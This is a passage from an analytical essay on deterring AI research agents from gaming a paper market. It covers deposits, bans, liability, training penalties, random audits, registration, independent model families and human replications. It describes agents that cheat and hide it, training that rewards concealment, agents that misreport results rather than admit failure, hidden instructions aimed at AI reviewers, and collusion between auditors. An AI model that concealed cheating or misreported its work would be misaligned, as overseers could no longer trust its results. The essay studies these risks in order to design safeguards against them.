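An AI agent has no savings to lose, so the penalty has to fall on somebody else or take a form other than money. The simplest penalty is a deposit that the operator forfeits. Deterring a $1,000 gain takes a deposit of $49,000 per paper, or $49 million for all 1,000 papers, when the budget for checking them is $100,000.

Operators with many papers could deposit much less in total if they lost the stake and the gains on all their papers after one proven fraud. A single stake of $49,000 would then be enough however many papers an operator submitted. An operator with 50 false papers would have about a 64 percent chance of losing both. But an honest operator with 50 papers would have about a one-in-five chance of at least one false accusation, at the AI auditor's error rate with the full record, so the second check is essential.

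A doctoral student could not afford even $49,000. Tomašev and colleagues concede that staking favours well-funded institutions, which can lock up money for longer and spread their risks, much as bounty deposits favour companies over individuals.

A sponsor could instead ban the operator from the market. A ban costs nothing up front, but it deters only an operator whose future participation is worth more than the required penalty. If an honest paper brings in $200, a ban has to deprive the operator of 245 future papers to match a $49,000 penalty. A ban also depends much more on verified identity than a stake does, because an operator with 50 accounts needs 50 stakes but can escape a ban by opening a new account.

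Legal liability could apply to people who have posted no stake. Tomašev and colleagues think existing practice would mostly still apply, since institutions already answer for the negligence of their staff. They want logs detailed enough to show whether a failure came from the design or the execution. Liability should worry a university, which has assets and a reputation, more than a company with one owner and no money, which has little to lose.

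The remaining option is to penalise the agent itself by lowering its reward in training. Suppose the developer audits every training run and gives the agent 1 point for an accepted paper, −1 for detected cheating and 0 for honestly reporting failure. An agent that cheats openly is caught 80 percent of the time and averages 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 points. An agent that hides its cheating is caught 20 percent of the time and averages 0.8 − 0.2 = +0.6. Training will therefore discourage open cheating and strengthen concealment.

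A heavier penalty deters gaming only until the agent gets better at hiding it. A penalty of 4 points removes the incentive when the detection rate is 20 percent, but at 2 percent it takes 49 points, the same ratio as in the budget example. The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) concludes that agents optimised to produce results will sometimes misreport rather than fail, and that this tendency seems to come from the agent rather than its instructions. Kirgis and colleagues found no sign of it in their two projects, so it is not universal.

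Developers could reward honest reports of failure, which gives the agent a better alternative to cheating. They could also keep at least one kind of audit out of training. If an agent has never received a reward for passing an audit, its results on that audit are more likely to show whether it has become honest or just harder to catch.

### Six safeguards and the attacks they stop

The penalty matters less if other safeguards make detection more likely. Each of the six safeguards in the table stops some attacks but not others.

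| Safeguard | What it stops | What gets past it | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret random selection | Tuning a paper to avoid an audit; choosing a friendly auditor | Faults the auditor can't recognise | Auditing papers that nobody doubts |
| New data | Results found by trying many analyses; leaked test data | Trivial claims and lucky guesses | Often the largest bill and the longest wait |
| Registration of all attempts | Submitting the best of many versions | Attempts on a private computer | Running agents where the sponsor can log them |
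| Full working records | Numbers and methods that don't match the work | Edited logs and flawed designs | Storage, privacy and time to read them |
| Separate operators and model families | Self-audits, collusion and some shared errors | Mistakes that most models make | Fewer eligible auditors |
| Some human-run replications | AI resolvers that are wrong together | Faults outside the sample | Highest cost per claim |

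Choosing auditors at random adds almost no cost once a sponsor has decided to pay for audits. The draw should happen after the producer has submitted the final version and can no longer change it. Random selection is less reliable if one operator secretly controls many of the auditors. If an operator controls 30 percent of them and a majority of three decides each case, it will control the verdict about 22 percent of the time. If all three must approve a paper, the operator can force an approval only about 3 percent of the time, but any one of its auditors on the panel can block a rival's work.

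New data is much more useful when the producer has already committed to an analysis. *Auditable AI-Assisted Research Writing* (2026) describes a project on provincial funding guidelines that registered its main test in advance and ran it under seal on material from years its operators had never read. A check in the plan failed, and the researchers withdrew the claim instead of reinterpreting it. This is one project's account of its own conduct, so it shows that the procedure can work but not how often others would follow it.

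A producer can get around registration by fitting many models on a private computer and then registering only the plan it prefers. Miao and colleagues' agents fitted 100 models for $1.68. The first stage of the DeepMind proposal doesn't prevent this, because a hash proves that a plan existed but doesn't reveal the plans that the producer left out. A sponsor could release the data only on its own machines and require agents to work there, with software recording every run. That would work for a new dataset, but not for public data that a producer already has.

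Reviewers often judge a paper differently when they can see the full records of the research. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* describes ResearchArena, a test in which agents from several companies carried out complete research projects. When automated reviewers saw only the manuscripts, the best agent's papers scored as well as the average human submission to the machine-learning conference ICLR. Reviewers who could also see the underlying files, and human reviewers, found that these scores overstated the papers' quality.

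Separate operators prevent the most direct conflicts of interest. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), another survey, attributes attacks on AI reviewers partly to a lack of independence between producer and reviewer, and recommends screening papers for hidden instructions. Separate model families address the risk that an auditor may overlook the same mistakes as the agent that wrote the paper. If shared blind spots cut the detection rate from 80 to 20 percent, the penalty required at the original budget rises from 49 to 199 times the gain.

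Human-run replications are too expensive to use widely, but they are the only safeguard here that doesn't depend on at least one AI being right. Even if an AI resolver's verdicts match the human results on all 20 claims in a sample, its true rate of disagreement could still be as high as 14 percent. At $10,000 each, those 20 replications would cost twice the budget in the example, so several sponsors would probably have to share them.

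### Combinations that cover producers and checkers

A sponsor can spend a lot on one side and leave the other open. The table shows how some combinations would probably perform.

| Combination | Against producers | Against checkers |
|---|---|---|
| A market price alone | Weak: they can tune the paper | Weak: they can trade on their own papers or share an error |
| Records, registered attempts and random audits, all by one company's AI | Good for computational claims | Weak: every verdict depends on one company and its models |
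| Independent auditors who see only the paper | Weak: the paper hides discarded attempts | Good |
| Records, registered attempts and secret random audits by separate operators and models | Good for computational claims | Good, except for errors that most models share |
| The same, plus new data and some human-run replications | Good for claims about the world too | Good, and able to reveal shared errors |

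The fourth combination fits the $100,000 budget because most of its parts are conditions of entry rather than extra checks. The sponsor refuses papers without complete records, reruns the rest, and sends a random 25 to auditors who don't work for the producer or use its model. The sponsor still needs stakes or another penalty worth 49 times the gain from gaming, unless it can withhold payment until after the audit.

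The fifth costs far more, but the DeepMind proposal has a good way to fund it. Its escrow begins only when a finding earns money, so the revenue can pay for the replication, and nobody spends $10,000 on a claim that no one wants to use. But other agents may build on a finding long before it earns anything. Tomašev and colleagues would therefore record which results depend on which others, so that a failed replication automatically alerts everyone working on results that depend on the failed finding.
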